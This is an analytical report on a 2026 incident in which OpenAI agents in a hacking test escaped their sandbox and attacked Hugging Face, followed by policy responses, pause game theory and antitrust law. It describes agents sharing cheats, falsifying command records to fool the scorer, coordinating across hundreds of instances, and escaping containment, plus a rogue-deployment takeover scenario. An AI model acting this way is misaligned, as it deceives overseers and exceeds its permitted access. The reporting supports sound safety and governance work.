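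OODA Loop's *What Happened* adds that the models had started sharing ways to cheat during training, when a hacking test could not explain the behavior. The May incidents fit this argument, since they began with a spreadsheet task and a search for a protein file.

The other reading puts most of the blame on OpenAI. Axios reports that the company gave skilled hacking agents impossible tasks and days to work on them, left out many of its usual protections, and failed to act on several warnings. It had also told the models to hack, though KQED notes that it had not told them to leave the test environment. The researcher Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in Common Dreams, argues that very few people understand the limits of sandboxing or of the tools developers give their models.

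Some sceptics argue that a model has no intentions, so the only intent comes from the prompt. That is hard to reconcile with instructions that ruled out what the agents did, although OpenAI has not published the exact wording. Platformer argues more convincingly that a company can be responsible for its models' behaviour without fully controlling it.

After the attack, OpenAI ran an experiment that bears on both readings. It measured how readily a model attempting ExploitGym compromises computer systems outside its task, first with the simpler prompts that OpenAI uses for testing research models and then with the set-up it uses in its products. The product set-up includes a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and a harness (the software that connects the model to its tools). The model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could be more than 100 times lower with the product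 set-up.

This suggests that a fairly easy precaution could have prevented much of the behaviour. The test's purpose justified switching off the filters that block hacking. It is harder to see why OpenAI did not tell the agents to stay within bounds, or why it did not run its monitors on the models' reasoning.

But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary in its technical report, and it gives the improvement without the starting rate. The risk may also have fallen less than the tendency did. In July, hundreds of agents used what a single agent had found and posted. With tens of thousands of agents running, one rare lapse could be enough to cause a similar incident if the agents can still communicate.

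The experiment also does little to weaken the case for misalignment. A model that behaves well only under the right standing instructions still has the tendency those instructions suppress. OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But OpenAI deliberately trains its models to be persistent and admits that it cannot ensure every training task is solvable. Its agents had also been leaving one another messages since May.

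Both readings are probably correct. Better supervision would likely have stopped the attack in July, but the agents would still have been trying to get out.

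## Why was this incident heeded when earlier ones were not?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 probably drew a response because it combined features that had appeared only separately in earlier incidents. Nobody had told the agents to attack, they broke into a real company, and an American developer admitted that the agents were its own. Officials were also more willing to listen, because a powerful Anthropic model had alarmed the US government a few months before.

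An incident works as a warning shot only if it does limited harm, gives evidence of a larger danger, reaches an audience that sees that danger, and leaves time to act. The July attack clearly met the first condition.

But low damage can also reassure people. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander writes that the economist Tyler Cowen took the attack as a sign that rogue AI might not be so bad. Alexander compares this reaction to that of a patient with early cancer who relaxes because the first symptom is a mild cough. A first case can show that a danger is real without showing how bad later cases will be. The comparison works only if the danger is likely to grow, which it probably is, because AI models keep getting better at hacking.

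### What people meant by "warning shot"

OpenAI took the attack as a warning that today's models are capable enough to cause "loss-of-control incidents". It expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, so it addressed the warning to the whole industry. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally".

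Some security specialists doubted OpenAI's motives. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the hacker and security expert Marcus Hutchins called the company's July announcement publicity first and an apology second. An AI that hacks a company unaided sounds impressive, but the August report was poor publicity because it listed missed warnings.

Writers on computer security mostly saw a different danger, that criminals would use AI models to carry out similar attacks. In July, Axios presented the attack as a warning to defenders. The specialists it interviewed expected freely downloadable models to be able to repeat the attack within months, and thought criminals could easily remove the models' safeguards. Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advised companies to check whether they could spot an AI inside their networks and shut it down quickly. This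 danger does not depend on AI disobeying anyone, because an obedient model working for a ransomware gang could do just as much damage.

AI safety researchers were more worried that no human had wanted the attack. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, as seeing "clear evidence" that society does not know how to build such agents safely. Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK government's AI Security Institute, said that until recently people had often dismissed misalignment as science fiction. In *Import AI 471*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) was most troubled by the agents' cooperation, including their willingness to sacrifice themselves for the group. He fears that AI systems coordinate better and much faster than people do.

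Others thought the attack revealed more about OpenAI than about AI. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep replied to OpenAI that humans had designed the experiment, lowered the safeguards and decided to keep going after the warning signs. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 7 September that standard security measures and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented this and similar incidents (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026).

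If Narayan is right, the danger was manageable in July, but it may not stay that way. Narayan also noted that the affected organisations had all met their own countries' security standards, and warned that AI could advance faster than the means of controlling it. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

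These readings call for different remedies. A company worried about criminals will strengthen its defences, but that does little to stop its own agents from pursuing goals nobody gave them. Governments could take the July attack seriously and tighten their cybersecurity rules without making progress on the problem of losing control of AI.

### Could this be the last clear warning?

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack for METR, calls it a major warning shot and fears that there may not be another one as clear. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, or one agent that had created several helpers. Finding that hundreds of agents had organised themselves made the incident look far more severe.

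Cotra's argument starts with how fast the behaviour changed. Six months earlier, the typical public example of reward hacking (getting a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend) involved a single agent, which might edit the tests its code had to pass or open a file of answers. By July 2026, agents were carrying out shared projects that outlasted any one agent's run. Cotra feels that this change is more than halfway from the earlier cases to a full AI takeover, beginning with the AI company itself.

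Cotra argues that another jump of that size could lead agents to set up a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running secretly on the company's computers. Cotra expects leading agents to be capable of this by about early 2027, though this is not a prediction of a takeover by then. Hidden agents could recruit newer and more capable models, weaken the company's monitoring, and gain influence as the company handed more of its work to AI. By that stage, governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems.

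The July agents tried to disguise their records from the automated scorer, but later agents could use similar techniques to hide from people. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators had, an agent pretended to run one command while it ran another. These were mostly small, fairly obvious experiments, but the trick also falsifies the record a human investigator would read. Cotra thinks agents that set out to deceive people could have concealed much more, and that AI companies might paper over what they found.

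Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, points out in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the public knows about the attack only because both companies chose to disclose it. None of the policies then in force for managing the risks of advanced models would have required them to. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, there would have been no outside victim to raise the alarm.

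There are several objections to Cotra's argument:

- "Halfway to takeover" is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring it. The attack gives evidence about how agents behave and how well they hack, but very little about whether they could run a company or seize military power.
- The July agents had impossible tasks and weak supervision. If developers fix both, the next jump may not come, or may come more slowly.
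- Detection may improve along with concealment. After the attack, OpenAI ran its automatic review system on some of the agents' recorded work, and the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.
- Clear warnings have kept coming. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, and in October 2026 Narayan gave a speech about another OpenAI agent, which had got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer.

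Cotra's worry about visibility is stronger than the six-month forecast attached to it. The objection about the "halfway" estimate is good and makes the forecast hard to rely on. The evidence on detection is weaker than it looks, because the July agents were trying to fool a scorer, not a monitor. The Medicare case also counts for little against Cotra. It took place in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Says an OpenAI Medicare-Style Breach Is Likely* (2026), so it cannot show whether later agents will be easy to catch.

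### How officials reacted

The best evidence that the warning reached an audience is a letter that Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and the attorneys general of fourteen other states sent to Altman on 3 August 2026 (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They accused OpenAI of releasing an experimental model "without reasonable controls or oversight" and suggested that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They told it to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and immediately stop any test that prompts its models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it could run such tests safely.

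On the same day, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a cybersecurity subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee, published a letter they had written on 31 July asking Altman for a briefing. They were concerned that the models had escaped and that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice in real time. They also raised the problem of safety filters that block defenders.

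The UK's AI Security Institute had reacted sooner. By 22 July its officials were investigating the breach and whether something similar could happen at other leading developers, according to *UK government probes OpenAI breach after 'unprecedented' hack* (Koopman, 2026). The government's statement was milder, saying that the institute was "studying the behaviour seen in this incident" as part of its existing work. The institute also investigated its own testing and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one of its hacking tests.

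The incident-reporting bill in Congress is weaker evidence, because Representative Nathaniel Moran's draft, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), is dated 23 June, almost three weeks before the intrusion began. According to PYMNTS, the bill would require AI companies to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, and the department to pass the most serious ones to Congress within 48 hours.

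A second bill has a similar history. On 23 July, Moran and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous system to shut down. But Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) dates the draft to 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The sponsors of both bills already had the idea, and the attack gave them a vivid example.

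Interest lasted through August. On 10 August, 19 House members asked for immediate hearings with Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as MeriTalk reported. The Alabama Attorney General (2026), who had signed the letter of 3 August, followed it with a subpoena on 24 August. OpenAI answered separate questions from Representative Greg Casar on 31 August, but Casar called the reply "insufficient" because the company had not released its logs.

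The warning seems not to have reached everyone. TheZvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, quotes an account of Altman's conversations with reporters at the Capitol after the AI employees' statement of 28 July. Asked whether the Hugging Face attack had come up with lawmakers, Altman replied "not really". He had an interest in downplaying the attack, and the House letter followed within days, but Congress evidently wanted to discuss other things too.

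Officials who did notice may also have chosen the wrong remedy. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cotra described "a lot of pressure to stop doing cybersecurity evaluations" and argued that stopping them would only hide dangerous abilities. The attorneys general had demanded a similar halt, though only until OpenAI could run the tests safely. Cotra also said that people in Washington sometimes suggest punishing the model. Cotra thought this could make matters worse, because punishing models for failing impossible tasks was a large part of what made the agents so desperate.

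### Earlier incidents that drew less attention

AI had been involved in serious hacking for months before July. The Decoder noted that METR had already recorded dozens of incidents in which agents at the major AI companies acted against their developers' or users' intentions. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an early August 2026 essay from Digital Spirits, discusses four earlier cases and why so few people reacted to them.

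In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group it called GTG-1002 had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in several successful operations. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people directing it. This was front-page news, and the House Homeland Security Committee asked Amodei to testify, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). But the committee's December hearing, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, also covered quantum computing and cloud services, and interest had faded by the new year.

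Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and election authorities. AI did roughly three-quarters of the work. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence. The security company Dragos later found that Claude had also helped breach a large water utility, where it identified the systems that control physical equipment and worked out a possible way into them, although reaching them was not the aim of the attack. The case did far more harm than the July attack, but Digital Spirits found hardly any reaction from the press or policymakers.

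When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it disclosed that the model was very good at escaping from sandboxes. In testing, Mythos had broken out onto the internet and posted on public web pages without instructions to do so. The disclosure was in a 244-page system card, a technical document about the model's abilities and risks, and few people seem to have noticed it.

**JadePuffer.** On 1 July 2026 the security company Sysdig described a ransomware attacker that it believed was the first on record to be fully automated. Only a few specialist outlets covered it. This is the least informative of the four cases, because OpenAI's admission less than three weeks later left little time for a response to develop.

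Mythos's hacking ability drew a great deal of comment in Washington, while its escapes drew little. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed House committee staff on models with this ability in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). In June, President Trump issued an order inviting developers to give the government early access to new models. The same month, the government placed temporary export controls on Mythos and its public counterpart, Fable. This was a stronger response than anything the letters of 3 August asked for, but officials feared what people might do with the model rather than what it might do by itself.

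### What made the difference

The table compares the four earlier cases with the July attack on the features that might explain the response.

| Incident | Did it harm an outside organisation? | Did the developer announce it? | Did a person direct it? | Official response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-1002 | Yes | Yes | Yes | One hearing, shared with other topics |
| Mexican agencies | Yes | No | Yes | Hardly any |
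| Mythos Preview escapes | No | Yes, in a long technical document | Not the web posts | Strong, but to the model's hacking ability |
| JadePuffer | Probably | No | Probably, at the outset | Hardly any |
| July 2026 attack | Yes | Yes | No | Letters, a subpoena and a UK inquiry |

Digital Spirits suggests that the July attack was a better story. An AI that escapes from a laboratory and hacks a company is science fiction come true, and it is much easier to grasp than a chart of rising test scores. The essay puts even more weight on who announced it. OpenAI publicised the attack prominently and stressed that it mattered, whereas news of the Mexican case came from little-known security firms. This helps explain why few people heard about the Mexican case or the Mythos escapes, but not why people forgot GTG-1002 within weeks, since Anthropic had publicised that well too.

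A named victim was not enough to get an incident heeded either, because Mexico's tax authority is at least as recognisable as Hugging Face and lost much more. The lack of a victim may still keep an incident out of the news. On 20 July, the day before it admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI described how another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Neither the attorneys general nor the House members mentioned the GitHub incident in their letters, though that may be only because the Hugging Face breach was the bigger story.

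OpenAI's admission probably mattered a good deal. Hugging Face had already reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but the inquiry, the letters and the subpoena all came after OpenAI identified itself on 21 July. Governments may simply have needed more than five days to react, so the timing is only suggestive. But the admission also gave American officials somebody to hold responsible. The attorneys general wrote almost entirely about OpenAI's conduct and could threaten the company with state law, a power they did not have over Chinese state hackers or an unidentified attacker in Mexico.

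The July attack also stands out because the agents themselves decided to attack. JadePuffer may have been fully automated, but somebody presumably set it up to extort money. Toner calls the July attack the first cyberattack that AI conceived as well as carried out, and Hobbhahn stressed that it was unintended and did real harm. The Mythos escapes showed some of the same independence but had no victim, and hardly anyone noticed them. Autonomy seems to have made the July attack frightening mainly because somebody outside the laboratory was harmed.

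The attack was also technically more serious than some of the others because OpenAI's models found and used previously unknown flaws. According to Digital Spirits, this may partly explain why officials singled out OpenAI even after Anthropic disclosed break-ins of its own.

There are too few cases to tell how much each feature contributed, and the order of events makes the comparison harder. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Kahn and Forlini that the July attack might not have prompted regulation on its own. It came only months after Mythos had alarmed American policymakers, and together the two made a trend that was hard to dismiss. On this view, the earlier incidents had some effect, and the same attack in November 2025 might have led to little more than another hearing.

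## Why is it hard for rival developers to slow down together, and what could an incident change?

Rival developers find it hard to slow down together because any company that slows down alone falls behind. An incident like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face can make them more afraid of racing, but it doesn't give them a reason to think the others will slow down too. Axios calls this situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. That description fits if developers expect racing to do moderate harm. If they expect severe harm, they face a different problem, which is easier to solve but still requires trust.

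### A two-developer example

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each either pace their work or race. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. If both pace, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 5 minus H, where H is the harm each expects if anyone races. If only one races, the racer gets 8 minus H and the other gets 1 minus H. Both suffer the harm, because a disaster caused by one company's AI would also hurt its more careful rival.

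When H is 2, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | B paces | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | −1, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, −1 | 3, 3 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by pacing and 6 by racing. If B races, A gets −1 by pacing and 3 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same goes for B. So both race and get 3 each, when both could have had 4 by pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to pace would not solve it, because each developer would gain by breaking the promise.

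When H is 5, the payoffs change:

| | B paces | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | −4, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, −4 | 0, 0 |

If B paces, A now gets 4 by pacing and only 3 by racing, so A no longer has a reason to race. But if B races, A gets 0 by racing and −4 by pacing, so A should race too. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate, but only if it is confident that the other will.

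Let *p* be the probability that B will pace. Pacing gives A an average of 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 4. Racing gives A 3*p*. Pacing is better only when 8*p* − 4 is greater than 3*p*, which means *p* must be above 0.8. A developer that is 75% sure its rival will pace should therefore race, even though it expects racing to do great harm and would prefer that both paced.

For any value of H, the same calculation gives a threshold of 4 divided by H. When H is below 4, the threshold is above 100%, so no amount of confidence is enough. The threshold falls to 50% when H is 8 and 20% when H is 20. Developers that fear the harm more therefore need less trust in their rivals, but the threshold never reaches zero, because a developer that paces while its rival races suffers the harm anyway and also falls behind.

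### What an incident could change

Suppose an incident convinces A that H is 5, while B still believes it is 2. B will race whatever A does. If A understands how B sees the situation, A expects B to race and so races too, since 0 is better than −4. An incident that frightens only one developer therefore leaves both racing.

Frightening both developers may not be enough. If each now believes that H is 5 but thinks the other still believes it is 2, each will expect the other to race and will race too. They need the danger to be *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone else knows, and so on. Public incidents create common knowledge better than private warnings do. If OpenAI's leaders had been alarmed by what their agents did in May and June 2026, Anthropic and Google would not have known. After OpenAI admitted its part in the July attack, everyone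 in the industry could see the same evidence and see that their rivals had seen it.

But even when both developers know that H is 5, and each knows that the other knows, they can still end up racing, because each may fear that the other will get scared and race. An incident cannot remove that fear and might make it worse. A company's promise to slow down is hard to trust if the company does not know what its own models are doing, and OpenAI did not link the intrusion to its own agents until a week after it ended.

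Public promises also do not establish whether developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, treats this as a serious offer from a company with a great deal to lose. A player in an assurance game would make such an offer, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma might too, because it is easy to make and could persuade a rival to slow down. Anthropic's condition that others pause verifiably is more informative, since a company that planned to cheat would have less reason to ask for inspections.

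### What the example leaves out

There are more than two frontier developers, which makes trust harder to establish. Suppose there are five, H is 5, and a single racer is enough to cause the harm and leave the others behind. Each developer must then be 80% sure that all four of its rivals will pace. If the rivals decide independently, it must be about 95% sure of each one. Felstead points to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked every lab to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

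Other companies, including Chinese ones, could also catch up during a pause. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett considered the worry about China overblown. They expected any pause to be too short for Chinese companies to gain much, and thought that American export controls on chips and fear of the Communist Party's reaction would hold them back. The first reason still applies to a short pause, but the others look weaker in 2026, when Axios describes Chinese open-weight models as closing the gap. Hugging Face used one to analyse the July attack.

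Investors may also resist a slowdown. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Alaga and Schuett think investors would have to accept a pause if all the leading developers joined, because there would be few better companies to fund. That is probably right, but it would ease the pressure from investors only after the developers had agreed to pause.

Governments could change the payoffs by fining companies that race. In the example with H at 2, a fine of more than 4 would make pacing the better choice whatever the rival did. But governments can also encourage racing, and the Trump administration wants American developers to stay ahead of China.

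The example also assumes that each developer chooses once, without seeing what the other does, whereas real developers choose repeatedly. If each could immediately detect the other racing and respond by racing too, neither could get ahead by cheating. They would be choosing between both pacing, worth 4 to each, and both racing, worth 3 to each when H is 2. Good inspection could therefore help even developers who are not especially frightened.

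### How developers could check on one another

According to Fortune (2026), the AI companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. At a minimum, an inspector would have to check how much computing power a company uses, what it is training, and which models it runs internally.

Computing power is probably the easiest of these to monitor. Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide and come from few suppliers. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI work on demand. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours an eventual worldwide halt, but they argue that the ability to stop would be useful even to people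 who doubt a halt is needed.

Much of this system does not exist yet. Barnett and Scher list about 400 open research questions, including which computers governments would need to monitor after a halt and how they could tell that known computers were not being used to break it. They also warn that frontier training may not always need so many chips.

Counting chips does not show what they are being used for, so checking on training requires access to the company. Alaga and Schuett suggest giving an outside body the right to read documents, interview employees and attend meetings, and giving employees a protected way to report violations. Inspection has become harder since 2023 because reinforcement learning can look much like ordinary use of a finished model from the outside.

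Some technical checks could show whether a company is running the model it said it was. An auditor could calculate a *hash* of the approved model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The company that owns the computers could then check that the model in use has the same hash. Auditors could also put secret test questions to the approved model and the one in use, and compare the answers. Alaga and Schuett proposed these checks after OpenAI disclosed that the version of GPT-4 it released differed from the one outside testers had examined. They also suggest that chips might eventually run only models that carry an auditor's digital signature.

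Developers' internal use of their models is the hardest to check. The prototype that did most of the damage in July 2026 was never meant for release, so inspectors who looked only at public products would have missed it. An agreement that limited only releases would also have let OpenAI keep training and using the prototype.

None of the possible inspectors is ideal:

- **Rival developers** have the expertise, but companies do not want competitors to see their secrets. In a 2023 survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, inspection by other labs was among the least popular safety measures, though more respondents agreed with it than disagreed.
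- **Cloud companies** could write a pause into their terms of service and cut off customers who broke it. But Google sells cloud computing and also develops frontier models, so it would be policing itself.
- **Independent auditors** are more neutral, but they depend on the company for access, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI after the July attack.
- **Governments** can compel access and negotiate with other governments, though few have enough technical staff.

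METR's visit tested whether outsiders could reconstruct one known event. Checking a pacing agreement would be harder, because the auditor would have to show that no violation had occurred anywhere in the company. That requires continuous access, and developers have moved some way towards it. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

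### Would competition law allow it?

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Felstead, who works on antitrust at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that agreements to limit output are a standard example. In a joint pause, rivals would agree not to develop or release products, so a court might well treat it as illegal *per se*.

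A safety defence could fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that a court might be more sympathetic if the danger were catastrophic and fell mostly on people outside the market. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn it about the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

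Antitrust law makes it harder for rival developers to trust each other to slow down. The terms that would reassure them, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. A vague understanding would be safer in court, but developers would have less reason to rely on it.

Competitors have more freedom to cooperate on safety if they do not agree to limit what they produce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to stop Chinese companies from copying their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Shared tests and standards are probably defensible too, as long as each company decides for itself what to do with the results. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*,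 argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of scrutiny can deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which left companies unsure what the agencies would accept, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and took comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). Omeed Assefi, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, called collaboration that helps competition "not only permissible but also encouraged", as quoted by the law firm Arnold & Porter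 (2026). In April, he also warned AI companies about unlawful collaboration and information-sharing, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

Officials became more hostile in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Another senior US official wanted to hear more before judging any safety collaboration (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). By October, the administration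 was accusing the companies of trying to protect their position (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable. The payoffs in the two-developer example include only the developers' own gains and losses. Pacing together could benefit them partly by hurting customers, who would wait longer for better products, or newcomers, who could not afford to meet the new rules. The companies might sincerely fear a disaster and also welcome less competition.

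Congress has considered narrower measures. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a limited antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discussed a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Such a measure could make it easier to share warnings after an incident like the July attack, but it would not necessarily cover an agreement to slow down.

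Most of the antitrust experts on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but thought guidance would help. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert noted that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another said it would be wrong to let agencies trade off competition against safety, because they lack both the authority and the expertise.

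Guidance would leave a large gap, because others besides federal officials can sue. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly on 12 September, when the leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. The plaintiffs also cite the statement that AI employees signed in July. They accept that any company may slow down by itself.

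The claim looks ambitious because general expressions of support do not show what anyone agreed to limit. But it could make executives more careful in their public statements, which are one of the few ways they can reassure one another. Altman had replied to Amodei that companies need not wait for an exemption before starting work on safety. That is true of many joint projects, but a joint pause without an exemption would be riskier.

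European law raises similar problems. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition and makes them void. Alaga and Schuett think even talking to a rival about plans to pause could break this rule. Article 101(3) exempts agreements that promote technical progress, but only if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary, and the companies cannot eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. A pause by every leading developer might fail the last condition. Constantin notes that Europe has no authority that companies could ask for a waiver like the one Amodei wants. In September, the EU's antitrust chief argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk.

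### The Coordinated Pausing proposal

Alaga and Schuett's proposal is the most detailed plan for a joint pause. They wrote it in 2023 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model "fails", meaning that it proves too dangerous, its developer stops training it. The developer also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to any already released, and stops publishing related research.
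3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, and adds protections. An outside body should probably oversee this.
5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The plan has four versions. The last column of the table gives Felstead's view of the legal risk. Only the entry for the mutual auditor is condensed, from his judgement that such an auditor is "more defensible" than a direct agreement but still restrains competitors.

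| Version | Who runs the tests? | What makes developers pause? | Who decides when to resume? | US antitrust risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Public pressure | Each developer | Little |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | A contract with penalties | The developers together | High |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | Each developer's contract with the auditor | The auditor | Moderate |
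| Required pausing | An outside auditor | The law | A regulator | Very low |

Alaga and Schuett favour the mutual auditor as a compromise between what would work and what companies might accept. They think the law should eventually require pausing. In 2023 they knew of only one organisation ready to serve as the auditor, ARC Evals, which later became METR.

Alaga and Schuett mainly argue that a pause would give researchers time to study a dangerous model before anyone built a more powerful one. It would also give developers a reason to help make their rivals' models safer, since one failure would stop everybody. But a company that was behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and a leader might want one to hold back its rivals. If researchers kept improving their methods during the pause, AI could also advance suddenly when it ended. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge these problems and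 that nobody has tested the claimed benefits.

### Would the July 2026 attack have triggered a pause?

The attack would probably not have triggered a pause automatically, because the trigger is a failed test of dangerous abilities rather than an incident. ExploitGym tests one relevant ability, exploiting software flaws, for which Alaga and Schuett knew of no test in 2023. But they left the danger threshold for others to set, and without one, no ExploitGym score counts as a failure.

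The score might also have been misleading, because the agents could produce correct flags without solving the tasks. Alaga and Schuett worried that developers would train models to pass safety tests, but in July the agents themselves were trying to fool the scorer. Their cheating would have made the models look more capable, and so made a pause more likely. A future model that understood the pausing scheme might hide its abilities to avoid a pause.

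The most alarming part of the attack was that no human had told the agents to do it. That concerns what models tend to do, whereas the proposal focuses on what they can do. Alaga and Schuett say alignment tests could also trigger a pause, but leave the details for later work.

A sensible auditor might still have treated the attack as a failed test, because breaking into a real company is stronger evidence of hacking ability than a test score. The voluntary version is the most flexible. Alaga and Schuett expected that a single incident could cause enough public outcry to put serious pressure on developers.

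OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym run continue after the alert of 27 June. A mutual auditor from outside the company, if it had been in charge of the test, would have had less to lose by stopping the run and could have warned other developers more than three weeks before OpenAI's public admission. But it might also have dismissed the activity as normal for a hacking test.

Even a prompt pause after a failed test could have come too late, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during the test. Alaga and Schuett recognised that drawing out a model's dangerous behaviour could be dangerous, yet under their plan the model is isolated only after it fails. To deal with another attack like this one, a pacing agreement would have to require developers to secure the sandbox before testing and to treat a serious escape as a reason to pause, whatever the model scored.

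## What did developers change on their own?

After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training and testing, tightened their monitoring and gave outside assessors more access. Neither had a promise from its rivals to do the same. The pauses were fairly short, and OpenAI still released three new models in September.

| Developer | What it paused | How long | What followed |
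| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, over by 18 August | Training resumed |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August | Smaller runs went ahead to test the safeguards |
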